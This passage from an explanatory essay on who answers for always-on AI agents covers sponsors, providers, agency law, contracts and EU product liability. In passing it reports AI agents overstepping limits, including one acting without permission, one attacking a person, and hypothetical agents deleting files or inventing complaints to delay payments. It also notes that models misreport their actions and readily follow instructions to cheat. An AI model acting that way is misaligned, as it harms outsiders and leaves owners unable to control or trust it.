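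This deals with hidden owners better than with unpaid victims, because Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability by default. If the supplier loses $50,000, it can collect $5,000 from the A-corp, but to get the rest it has to show that one of the exceptions applies. Arbel and colleagues defend the limit partly as a way to encourage people to use A-corps. They also argue that making owners pay for harm they couldn't practicably have prevented deters nothing.

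But liability can also affect whether people deploy an agent at all, and the supplier needs the money whether or not anyone could have prevented the loss. Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed. Requiring A-corps to hold enough money or insurance would also help, since an owner could otherwise put a small sum into a company and let it take large risks with other people's interests.

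Legal personhood for agents is still a proposal. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI agents aren't legal actors and can't make agreements or hold property. According to Truthdig, American states are writing laws to prohibit AI personhood.

### What people can demand of an agent anyway

An owner can set standards for an agent's behavior even if the agent is not a legal person. The owner can require it to stay within its scope, ask when it is unsure, disclose what it did and stop when told to.

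Staying within scope sometimes means failing at the task. If the payment service refuses a $700 invoice, the bookkeeping agent should report that it couldn't pay, and shouldn't try again with two payments of $350. Getting an agent to ask when it is unsure is harder, because it won't ask when it is wrong but confident. The agent should disclose failed attempts and side effects as well as finished work.

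An agent that accepts a stop doesn't delay, argue its way out or hand the task to another agent. The bioethicist in Truthdig calls the owner's power to pause or disable an agent "interrupt authority", and thinks owners should be able to use it without bargaining with the agent. Owners also need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation, such as cancelling the bank token.

Some developers have published rules that set similar standards for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so it is better evidence of what Microsoft intends than of how its current models behave.

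OpenAI's rules on scope look most like a mandate. The September 2025 Model Spec requires a model on a long task to stay within an agreed scope, which covers subgoals, tools and acceptable side effects such as spending. Each scope must also include a point at which work stops unless someone renews it. The rewritten bookkeeping mandate has end dates for the same reason.

Microsoft's draft rulebook bars models from expanding their own goals and tells them to fail a task if finishing it would break a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution leaves more to the model's judgment. It asks Claude to avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. This can cover situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but Claude has to guess what those people would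 want. Microsoft's rules are easier to apply, at least when they are clear.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ somewhat on when a model should ask its user. The Model Spec tells a model to check with the user if it isn't sure the user would approve of a side effect. Anthropic's constitution says that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask while working, or make choices that are easy to reverse, but take special care before doing anything destructive. This approach suits an agent whose owner is asleep, provided the agent correctly judges what is reversible. A payment, for example, may be easy to recover from a regular supplier but probably not from a fraudster.

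The Model Spec asks models to tell users about side effects, and Anthropic wants Claude to be open about its reasoning. Microsoft's draft code of conduct prohibits models from hiding their reasoning from reviewers and requires them to communicate in ways people can understand, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. An owner needs to know what the agent did as well as how it reasoned, since a clear account of why it trusted a supplier is little use if it leaves out a payment.

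The three companies agree most closely about shutdown. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out evading shutdown as a goal, and Microsoft's draft requires models never to resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, though it may object openly. People can evidently require an agent to stop without first settling what it is, since Anthropic and Microsoft disagree on that question. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude could have moral status, while Microsoft states that its models are not conscious and rejects legal personhood for them.

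These rules don't make an agent loyal only to its owner. Microsoft's draft ranks its absolute constraints first, then the policies of the operator (the business that deploys the model), then the individual user's preferences. If the firm bought its bookkeeping agent from a software company, that company could be the operator, and its policies could override the owner's instructions. *Agents Aren't Agents* treats this as a basic difference from a human agent, who normally owes undivided loyalty to one principal. An AI agent has to follow rules from the companies that trained, hosted and adapted the model, as well as from its user.

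### Design requirements and legal duties

The developers' rules are *design requirements*, which set out how a company intends its product to behave. A *legal duty* binds a person or organization, and breaking it can lead to a lawsuit or a penalty. *Agents Aren't Agents* likewise argues that programming an agent to act "dutifully" doesn't place it under a legal duty.

If a model doesn't meet a design requirement, its developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw it. OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it acted without permission. That was a product decision, and the model had not broken any legal duty.

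A legislature can turn a design requirement about a model's behavior into a legal duty by placing it on the company that develops the model. According to Arbel and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires companies that develop the most advanced models to assess and mitigate the risk that a model will evade their control.

A contract can have a similar effect. The firm could buy its bookkeeping agent only from a seller that promises the agent will stop within a minute of being told to. Suppose the agent ignores the order and sends another $450 to a fraudster. The owner can cancel the agent's bank token, and the developer can retrain the model, but neither step recovers the $450. If the fraudster has disappeared, the firm has to claim the money from the seller or bear the loss.

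## What should the sponsor answer for?

The sponsor decided to use the bookkeeping agent, set its limits and benefits from its work, so people will usually turn to the sponsor first when a payment goes wrong. The sponsor may be a company or a person using a personal agent at home, and within a company an individual employee may also have that title. What each should answer for depends largely on what they could control.

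### Sponsors, owners and managers

Organizations can use Microsoft Entra Agent ID to register their agents and control what the agents can access. The system separates accountability for an agent's purpose from technical control over the agent.

| Role | Who usually has it | Required? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A developer or IT administrator | No | Change settings, credentials, owners and sponsors; disable, delete or restore the agent |
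| Sponsor | A business owner, product manager or team lead | Yes | Disable the agent, delete it in a way others can undo, change its sponsors, request access for it |
| Manager | The person the agent reports to in the organization | No | Request access for the agent's user account |

Microsoft's "owner" is a technical role, unrelated to owning the business. At the small firm, the business owner would probably be the agent's sponsor, and an outside IT consultant could be its technical owner.

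A sponsor can stop an agent but can't restart it. Microsoft's documentation used to list enabling agents among a sponsor's powers, but *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records that Microsoft removed this in September. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake now has to ask a technical owner or an administrator to restore it. This seems sensible, since a worried sponsor can act at once and a second person can check the agent before it resumes.

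Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) calls sponsors a "critical attribution mechanism". An administrator should be able to find out quickly who is responsible for an agent. But the named sponsor may not be paying attention to it. An employee who creates an agent without naming a sponsor usually becomes the sponsor by default, whether or not they are the best person to judge its work. An agent can also have up to 100 sponsors, including five groups, and with that many, each person may assume that someone else is reading the reports.

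### When a sponsor leaves

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a sponsor leaves the organization. Microsoft states in its governance overview that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. Its instructions for administrators instead list the transfer as a task they can add to a workflow for departing staff. Its deployment advice describes a transfer that happens without a workflow and without alerting anyone.

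Simform, which builds agent systems on Microsoft's cloud, also noticed the conflict and concludes that sponsorship transfers only if an administrator has added the task and the departing employee has a manager on record. Either way, the agent can keep running without anyone knowing that they are now responsible for it. An organization should therefore set up both the transfer and the notices, and test them before anyone leaves. The sponsor could also name a successor, but an administrator or technical owner must make that change in the administration site, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*.

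Expiring access is a better safeguard because it works even if everyone forgets. Microsoft lets organizations give an agent a package of permissions with an end date. The sponsor gets a warning as the date approaches and can ask for an extension, which may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access.

Microsoft is also previewing policies that require people to reconfirm an agent periodically, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. A separate preview policy disables agents after 90 days of inactivity and deletes them after 455. The inactivity policy would shut down an abandoned experiment but not the bookkeeping agent that keeps paying for a cleaner nobody needs, because that agent is active every month.

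### Employee, company and consumer

An employee who is the named sponsor has to explain the agent's conduct to their employer, and could lose the role or their job over it. That doesn't by itself make the employee liable to outsiders. If the agent falsely accuses a supplier of fraud, the supplier would normally claim against the firm, which put the agent to work and has more money. The employee could still be liable for their own wrongdoing, such as deliberately using the agent to send false invoices.

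The employer also decides how much time the sponsor has for the job. If a company gives one person 60 agents to sponsor and no time to review them, it can't reasonably blame that person for missing something in a report.

A consumer who sets up a personal agent has every role at once. They choose its purpose, connect its accounts and supervise it, and they may have to pay if it does harm. They have no IT department to restrict its access and no manager who takes over if they fall ill. They can also choose only among the settings the provider offers, so it would be unfair to hold them to the standard of a company with its own security staff. (The provider's contract may try to shift more of the risk to them anyway.)

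### Agency law with a human bookkeeper

Agency law deals with people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, often while the principal is absent. Most of the rules concern when the agent's acts bind the principal, and they are easiest to follow if the bookkeeper is human.

*Actual authority* covers what the principal told the agent to do and anything else the agent reasonably understands those instructions to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to pay the higher price, because the document was urgent and the boss never mentioned cost.

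*Apparent authority* depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. Suppose the bookkeeper orders $700 of supplies from the same shop every month, and the firm always pays. The owner then privately tells the bookkeeper to spend no more than $500. If the bookkeeper places another $700 order, the shop can probably hold the firm to it, because the firm's past payments gave the shop good reason to think the order was authorized. The bookkeeper's assurance alone wouldn't be enough to bind the firm.

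*Ratification* means accepting an unauthorized act afterwards. If the owner learns about the $700 order and uses the supplies anyway, the firm can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the bookkeeper lacked authority. To ratify an act, the owner generally has to know the important facts, so an owner who hasn't heard about the order hasn't ratified it.

Accidents and other wrongs fall under a different rule. An employer usually has to pay for harm an employee does within the *scope of employment*, even if the employer was careful. A van driver who hits a cyclist while making deliveries is within that scope, but a driver on a long personal errand usually isn't. An act can be within the scope even if the employer prohibited it, so a company that forbids speeding may still have to pay if its driver speeds to make a delivery on time.

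### What carries over to software

Desai and Riedl think applying these rules directly to AI agents would be a mistake. Legal agency begins with the consent of both sides, and software can't consent. The rules also rely on penalties, and Desai and Riedl share the doubt in *Agents Aren't Agents* that penalties can discipline software.

One proposal is to use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. For example, a principal needs to set limits and be told what the agent has done. A human bookkeeper can hide a payment, but developers can build software that reports every payment and has little ability to skip one. This works best if the harness, not the model, produces the report, because models sometimes misdescribe what they did.

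Desai and Riedl are perhaps too confident that the ordinary systems of online commerce will restrain AI agents. They argue that an agent can't complete a purchase without the seller's cooperation, but Perplexity's assistant could shop on Amazon through a customer's browser even though Amazon objected.

If courts borrow from agency law, some doctrines will fit software better than others. Apparent authority and ratification mostly concern what the principal did and what people knew, so it matters less that the agent is a program. Implied authority is harder to apply because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court could instead consider what a reasonable person would have understood the mandate to cover.

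The scope of employment fits worst, because a bookkeeping agent doesn't run personal errands. Even the agent that attacked Shambaugh seems to have been pursuing its assigned purpose of contributing to scientific software, though in a terrible way. If a similar test applied to software, sponsors could rarely escape liability by arguing that an agent had acted for its own purposes.

People who deal with an agent also lose a protection when the agent is software. A human agent who doesn't reveal whom they act for becomes a party to the contract, so the other party can claim against them. A program has no assets to claim, so the other party has to find the sponsor. Sponsors should therefore make their agents name the person or company they act for before making a deal.

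A sponsor can be bound by a contract even if the software isn't legally an agent. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Even without agency law, a company can also be liable for what its software tells people. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled, but it linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and Air Canada then refused a partial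 refund.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had not taken the reasonable care it owed its customers to keep its information accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member wrote that the airline was in effect claiming the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission", and that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Agency law would hardly have helped Air Canada, since principals are often liable for what their agents tell customers.

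The case is a weak guide to standing initiative because it concerned a chatbot that answered a customer's question and took no unprompted action. The airline lost because it had been careless, so the decision doesn't settle whether a careful sponsor must also pay. An agent that works through other companies' websites is also harder to describe as part of its sponsor's own site. But the decision does give sponsors good reason to think that blaming the software is unlikely to excuse them.

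### Choosing the scope

A sponsor's duties begin before the agent runs. The sponsor decides whether the work suits an agent, what the agent may do, how much it could lose overnight and who can stop it. The sponsor also chooses the goal, and a vague goal can lead the agent to do things the sponsor would be ashamed to request outright.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling game. In the first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in cents, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

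| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues suggest that lying feels worse when you have to spell it out. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can't pretend not to know what will happen, but someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the method to the machine.

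The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A person who moved it one notch from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. The stakes were also small, at most 60 cents.

Ordinary written instructions, which are closer to a mandate, produced much less dishonesty than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine agents. By their own description, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. The study found no good evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. So a sponsor who writes in plain English won't necessarily drift into dishonesty. The danger is greater if the mandate is little more than a target, such as "keep our costs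 as low as possible".

The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. When told to cheat fully, human agents did so about 25% to 40% of the time across the die game and a similar experiment on reporting income for tax. The language models did so about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax experiment. These were older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may behave differently. An explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. A sponsor who replaces a clerk with an agent may lose someone who would have refused to cheat, so the sponsor should put prohibitions in writing, even those a decent clerk wouldn't need.

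Suppose the firm's owner tells the bookkeeping agent to keep as much cash in the account as possible, and the agent invents complaints about invoices to delay paying them. The owner never asked for lies, but chose a goal that lying would serve, didn't rule lying out and benefited from the delay. The owner should answer for that, and much more so if the complaints appeared in a morning report and the owner let them continue.

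### Watching and stopping

While the agent works, the sponsor is supposed to review its actions and stop it if necessary. People may not be able to do this well, even when they are awake and an approval gate shows them each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

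Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Nearly all of those requests could be safe, so the company also tested whether people catch dangerous ones. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check that Anthropic wanted to promote blocked 89% of the same commands.

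Testers in an artificial project had less to lose than people working on their own code, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. Still, the testers missed more than six in seven clearly dangerous commands, so a sponsor shouldn't rely on frequent approvals as the main protection.

People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject plans over taste as well as safety, but a plan at least gives them something to think about. The bookkeeping agent's owner would probably do better to review the supplier list once a month and approve a few unusual payments than to approve 40 routine invoices every morning.

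Reviewing an agent's work in the morning is enough for some jobs. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a user describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes, which a programmer can reject before they take effect. But a payment has already gone out by the time the firm's owner reads about it, so payments need limits that are enforced overnight without the owner.

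If a company relies on a person who can't really supervise an automated system, that person may take the blame for failures they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blame falls on the person nearest to the system, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and pilots used to automation suddenly had to fly by hand.

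A named sponsor could easily end up in the same position. Microsoft's sponsors can't change an agent's settings, and an employee who inherits an agent without being told may not know it exists. If that agent sends out customers' data, the employee's name will be the first one an investigator finds. The company should answer for having left the employee in that position.

Lack of control over an agent's individual actions doesn't excuse every sponsor. The firm's owner can't control each payment at two in the morning but did control the daily limit, the supplier list and the decision to let the agent make payments at all.

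The sponsor must also be able to stop the agent. Microsoft lets organizations disable one agent, every agent made from the same template, or all agents at once. It warns that a total block can break other services and push teams toward identities that are harder to track. A sponsor should know in advance which of these options to use, and somebody should have tested that option.

### Repairing the damage

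After something goes wrong, the sponsor should first prevent a repeat. Microsoft's procedure for a compromised agent is to disable it, examine the logs, and then either replace its credentials and restart it or retire it. Technical staff can do most of this, but they may need the sponsor to judge whether the agent's behavior was expected. For example, an unusual burst of payments could be fraud or normal activity for the end of the quarter.

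The sponsor also has to put things right with other people. If the agent has accused a supplier of fraud, the firm should withdraw the accusation wherever the agent made it, tell the supplier, and pay for any loss it is liable for, even if it has already shut down the agent. The sponsor should also tell affected people promptly, even if some details are still uncertain, because they may need to protect themselves. OpenAI waited 30 days after discovering the Medicare intrusion before telling the Australian government.

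### What is fair to ask of someone who was asleep

Suppose the cleaning company is still on the supplier list in January and bills the firm $300 for work it never did. The agent pays the bill at two in the morning, within its mandate. The owner should answer for leaving the cleaning company on the list, but not for failing to stop the payment. The owner can't supervise the agent while asleep, and the firm bought it partly so that nobody would have to supervise overnight.

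The morning report arrives at eight, and once the owner has had a reasonable chance to read it, having been asleep during the payment is no longer much of an excuse. If the owner ignores the report and the agent pays another false bill the next night, the owner should answer for the second payment much more fully than for the first. The same is true if the owner goes on vacation for two weeks without arranging for someone else to read the reports. People know they will sleep and travel, so it is fair to expect them to plan for it by pausing the agent, lowering its limits or naming a deputy who can stop it.

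If a firm's agent damages an outsider's business overnight despite sensible limits, the firm may have done nothing wrong, but the outsider had no say in the arrangement. There is a good case for making the firm compensate the outsider first, since it profits from the agent and can buy insurance. The firm could then try to recover some of the money from the provider if the product was defective. The case for making a consumer pay first is weaker if the consumer used the default settings and had no practical way to discover the defect.

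An employee named as the agent's sponsor should answer for less than the firm does. They should explain the agent's purpose, read the reports they have time for, stop the agent when they see a problem, and tell the firm when they can't do the job properly. They shouldn't be held responsible for the firm's decision to run an agent all night with nobody on call.

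## What should the provider answer for?

The firm's owner can decide how much the bookkeeping agent may spend, but can't retrain the model that chooses which invoices to pay. That model and the software that triggers it came from a provider, but "provider" can mean several companies. What each should answer for depends on which part of the agent it controls.

### Model developers, harness makers and service operators

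A *model developer* trains the model. A *harness maker* writes the software that gives the model its tools, triggers and permissions. A *service operator* runs the agent on its own computers for customers. OpenAI fills all three roles for dots, and Anthropic does the same for Claude Duet. The roles can be split between companies for Google's workplace agents, whose model may come from Anthropic.

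| | Model developer | Harness maker | Service operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to act | Shapes it in training | Can strengthen or weaken it with built-in instructions | Chooses which model customers get and when to replace it |
| Default triggers and limits | Has little control over them | Writes them into the software | Can change them for every customer |
| Monitoring | Sees test results, but sees live use only if it also hosts the model | Decides what the software can log | Can watch agents as they run |
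| Power to stop | Can withdraw a hosted model but not a downloaded one | Can publish an update, which users may ignore | Can suspend one agent or all of them |

Training has a large effect on how much initiative an agent takes. In the HALO tests, Qwen3.8-27B almost never chose to do nothing. A sponsor who switched to it from one of the best models in those tests would get a much more intrusive agent under the same mandate.

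Suppose the bookkeeping agent starts paying bills three weeks early. The model may act too readily, a tendency its developer could have reduced in training. The harness may come with a default checklist that includes "clear any unpaid invoices". Or the service operator may have just moved its customers to a newer model that interprets the same mandate more broadly. The owner sees the same early payments in each case and probably can't tell which company to complain to.

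### What the contracts say

The large providers' contracts put most of the risk on customers. OpenAI added a section on dots to its terms around September 30, 2026, a day after introducing dots, according to the change log in ConductAtlas' *Apps Used At Own Risk*. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, make users responsible for what dots do and share on their behalf, including payments. Users must set appropriate limits, review the dots' actions, monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with their bank. A careful sponsor should do most of this anyway, but OpenAI makes no matching promise in the section about how dots will behave.

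Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which predate Duet, make users responsible for all actions Claude takes for them. Users also agree not to rely on those actions without independently confirming their accuracy, which is hard to do when the agent acts overnight. Anthropic limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months. If someone who pays $20 a month loses $5,000 to an agent's mistake, they could recover at most $120 from Anthropic, assuming a court enforces the limit. Anthropic has separate terms for business customers.

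Meta uses even stronger language with businesses. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes terms effective October 30, 2026, under which business customers are "solely responsible" for Meta's AI features and assume all the risks. A business accepts these terms by continuing to use Meta's products. Separate terms also require it to *indemnify* Meta (cover its losses and legal costs) if someone brings a claim over the business's use of a Meta "Business Agent". If a shop's agent misstates the refund policy on WhatsApp, the shop may have to compensate the customer and pay Meta's legal costs.

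OpenAI's business terms also include a release of claims. In November, OpenAI narrowed it to claims arising from a business's own ChatGPT agent, after lawyers objected that the original wording could cover unrelated disputes, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*.

Terms like these are common. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) explains that suppliers typically sell software "as is", so the customer usually bears the loss if an agent wrongly authorizes a payment. That makes some sense for a tool the customer directs, but less for a finished agent that the customer can adjust little or not at all, such as one that answers suppliers' questions about payments. Mondaq's *Contracting For Agentic AI Solutions* recommends treating that kind of agent more like an outsourced service,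 with the provider promising to carry out defined tasks and accepting liability for some failures.

A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for such terms. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) suggests attaching a schedule that lists the systems an agent may access, what triggers it and when a person must approve its actions. This would put much of the mandate into the contract, so both sides could tell whether the agent exceeded it or the customer had changed it. Mayer Brown recommends the schedule mainly to protect providers, because a court could otherwise hold them responsible for actions they never expected. A small firm that accepts standard terms by clicking "I agree" is unlikely to get such a schedule.

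The law also limits the liability a provider can exclude by contract. For example, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets customers reverse some mistaken transactions, and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) argues that no disclaimer in an agent provider's contract can remove this right. But the rule concerns an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program and gets no chance to correct it. It fits less well when the user's own agent makes the mistake.

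### Why the contract doesn't bind an injured outsider

A contract generally binds only the people and companies that agree to it. If the bookkeeping agent tells other businesses that a supplier is a fraud, the supplier hasn't accepted the provider's terms, so the $100 limit in those terms doesn't apply to it. Astris Law's *AI agent liability*, which advises Australian businesses, says a vendor's terms don't bind the business's own customers or a regulator either.

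The contract can still affect who pays in the end. Suppose the firm has agreed to indemnify the provider, and the supplier wins $50,000 from the provider. The provider can then claim the $50,000 from the firm. If the firm has only $10,000, the provider bears the other $40,000. The supplier keeps its money in either case, because the indemnity binds only the firm and the provider.

Escaping the contract doesn't give the supplier a winning case, however. It still needs a legal reason to make the provider pay.

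### Negligence when nobody gave an instruction

Suppose a consumer's personal agent runs overnight, finds that a shared folder is almost full, and permanently deletes a cousin's family photos. Nobody asked it to free up space. The cousin has never used the agent, and a data recovery company would charge $2,000 to recover the photos.

To win a negligence claim against the provider, the cousin would generally have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. California's general duty is broad. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarizes it as making everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. Courts are often more reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, so a business that loses money because of an agent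 may have a harder case than someone who loses property.

A court has no request to compare the deletion with, so it has to examine choices the provider made earlier. It could consider why the agent had a tool for permanent deletion, whether the harness could have moved files to a recoverable trash folder first, and whether anyone had tested the agent on folders that several people share. The lack of an instruction may help the cousin, because the provider can't argue that it only did what its customer asked.

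Harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable company would have expected an agent with this tool to delete the wrong files sometimes, even if the provider didn't predict this particular deletion. Hawthorne (2026) writes in Law360, a legal publication, that leaders of prominent AI companies now publicly acknowledge that even the best safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorized actions, and that outsiders may get hurt. After such statements, those companies can't easily claim that this kind of harm surprised them. A specific warning to users may also help a provider show that it took care, but it doesn't protect a cousin who never saw it.

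Causation is easier to prove for some failures than others. If the provider left out a trash folder, the cousin can show that one would have saved the photos. If the cousin argues that better training would have made the model leave the photos alone, someone has to work out what a differently trained model would have done that night. That is hard, since even the same model might not repeat the deletion if an expert reran it with the same files. The cousin would do better to base the claim on the missing trash folder.

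A product liability claim may not require proof of carelessness. Under *strict liability*, the cousin would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. American courts haven't settled whether AI software is a product, but some are moving toward treating it as one. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida in 2025 let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. The ruling only let the case continue, and it concerned a chatbot that talks to its users, so it gives only modest support to a claim over an agent that deletes files. A separate Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator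 Josh Hawley).

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer and can be liable for defects even if it wasn't careless. The rules cover products that companies put on the EU market after December 9, 2026.

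If the cousin lived in the EU, they would have a fairly good claim for the photos, because the directive covers the cost of restoring an individual's personal data. The cousin would still have to prove that the agent was defective. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and one factor is how the company presents it. A company that advertises an agent as safe to leave running all night probably raises the standard it has to meet. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that courts can also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A provider may therefore also have to answer for behavior that the agent learns later.

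The directive divides responsibility among providers roughly by what they control. The company that sells the finished agent would normally be the manufacturer. A model developer could be liable as a component maker if a defect in its model made the agent defective. A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control can become a manufacturer too, according to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now*.

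Manufacturers of ordinary goods can often defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after the sale. Software companies lose that defense if the defect came from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The EU's Product Liability Directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. This rule suits always-on agents because the provider can change them after a customer signs up. For example, the provider might switch an agent to a new model six months later and cause it to mishandle files.

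The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A provider may have the only useful logs, so a court can order it to disclose them once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the provider fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective, and the provider has to prove otherwise. The court makes the same presumption if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, as Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains.

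But the directive would not help the bookkeeping firm, because only individuals, not companies, can claim under it. It also excludes purely financial losses, so even a consumer couldn't use it to recover money that an agent sent to a fraudster. A person in Shambaugh's position could probably claim only if the attack had caused medically recognized psychological harm. These are major gaps, since always-on agents mostly send messages, handle accounts and spend money. Other laws may still cover such losses.

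Each member state also has to put the directive into national law, and some were slow to prepare. In June 2026, Hungary was the only country that had adopted the legislation, and ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. On December 4, five days before the deadline, Ireland still hadn't published a draft, although its government had indicated it would be on time, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company, and may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

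Companies released Gemini Spark, Muse and dots before the new directive's starting date of December 9, so these products stay under the old directive unless a later update amounts to a substantial modification. Courts will have to decide which updates count. A small bug fix presumably doesn't, but a new model that changes how often an agent acts might.

Britain is considering similar rules. In October, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products, but it doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

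### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act instead requires companies to reduce risks before anyone gets hurt. Its duties become stricter as the potential for harm increases, and national law still mostly governs compensation (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding which job applicants to interview and whether a person is creditworthy, but not paying a firm's bills. An agent's classification therefore depends on its purpose, which a broad mandate could make unclear. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, whatever their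 customers use the models for.

A regulator can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the cousin doesn't receive the money. The breach could still help the cousin's own case, because of the presumption about safety rules in the product liability directive.

### Free software with no service operator

If the firm runs OpenClaw on its own computer, no outside company is watching the agent or able to suspend it. The firm has to do the service operator's work, which includes installing updates, keeping logs and having someone available to stop the agent. If OpenClaw sends its requests to a hosted model, the model's developer may still have some control, since the developer can refuse the requests or close the account. The developer doesn't have that control if the firm has downloaded the model.

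People who write free software usually disclaim responsibility for it, and so do some companies that give models away. The license for Meta's downloadable Llama models, which ConductAtlas quotes, puts all the risks of using the models and their output on the user.

The EU's new directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawmakers didn't want to discourage volunteers, who earn nothing from the software and may have no way to pay damages. The exemption ends if someone supplies the software for a price, or in exchange for personal data that they use for more than improving the software. If a consultant builds a paid bookkeeping product on free software, the consultant can be liable for a defect in the free part, even though the volunteers who wrote it can't be.

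This seems broadly fair, but it can leave an injured person with only the sponsor to claim from. Volunteers also keep some accountability, because they choose defaults that thousands of people may never change, such as whether an agent can run commands without asking. If they learn that a default is causing harm, they should fix it and warn users, even if no court would make them pay.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

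Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), is broad enough to cover every kind of provider, as well as the sponsor. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted.

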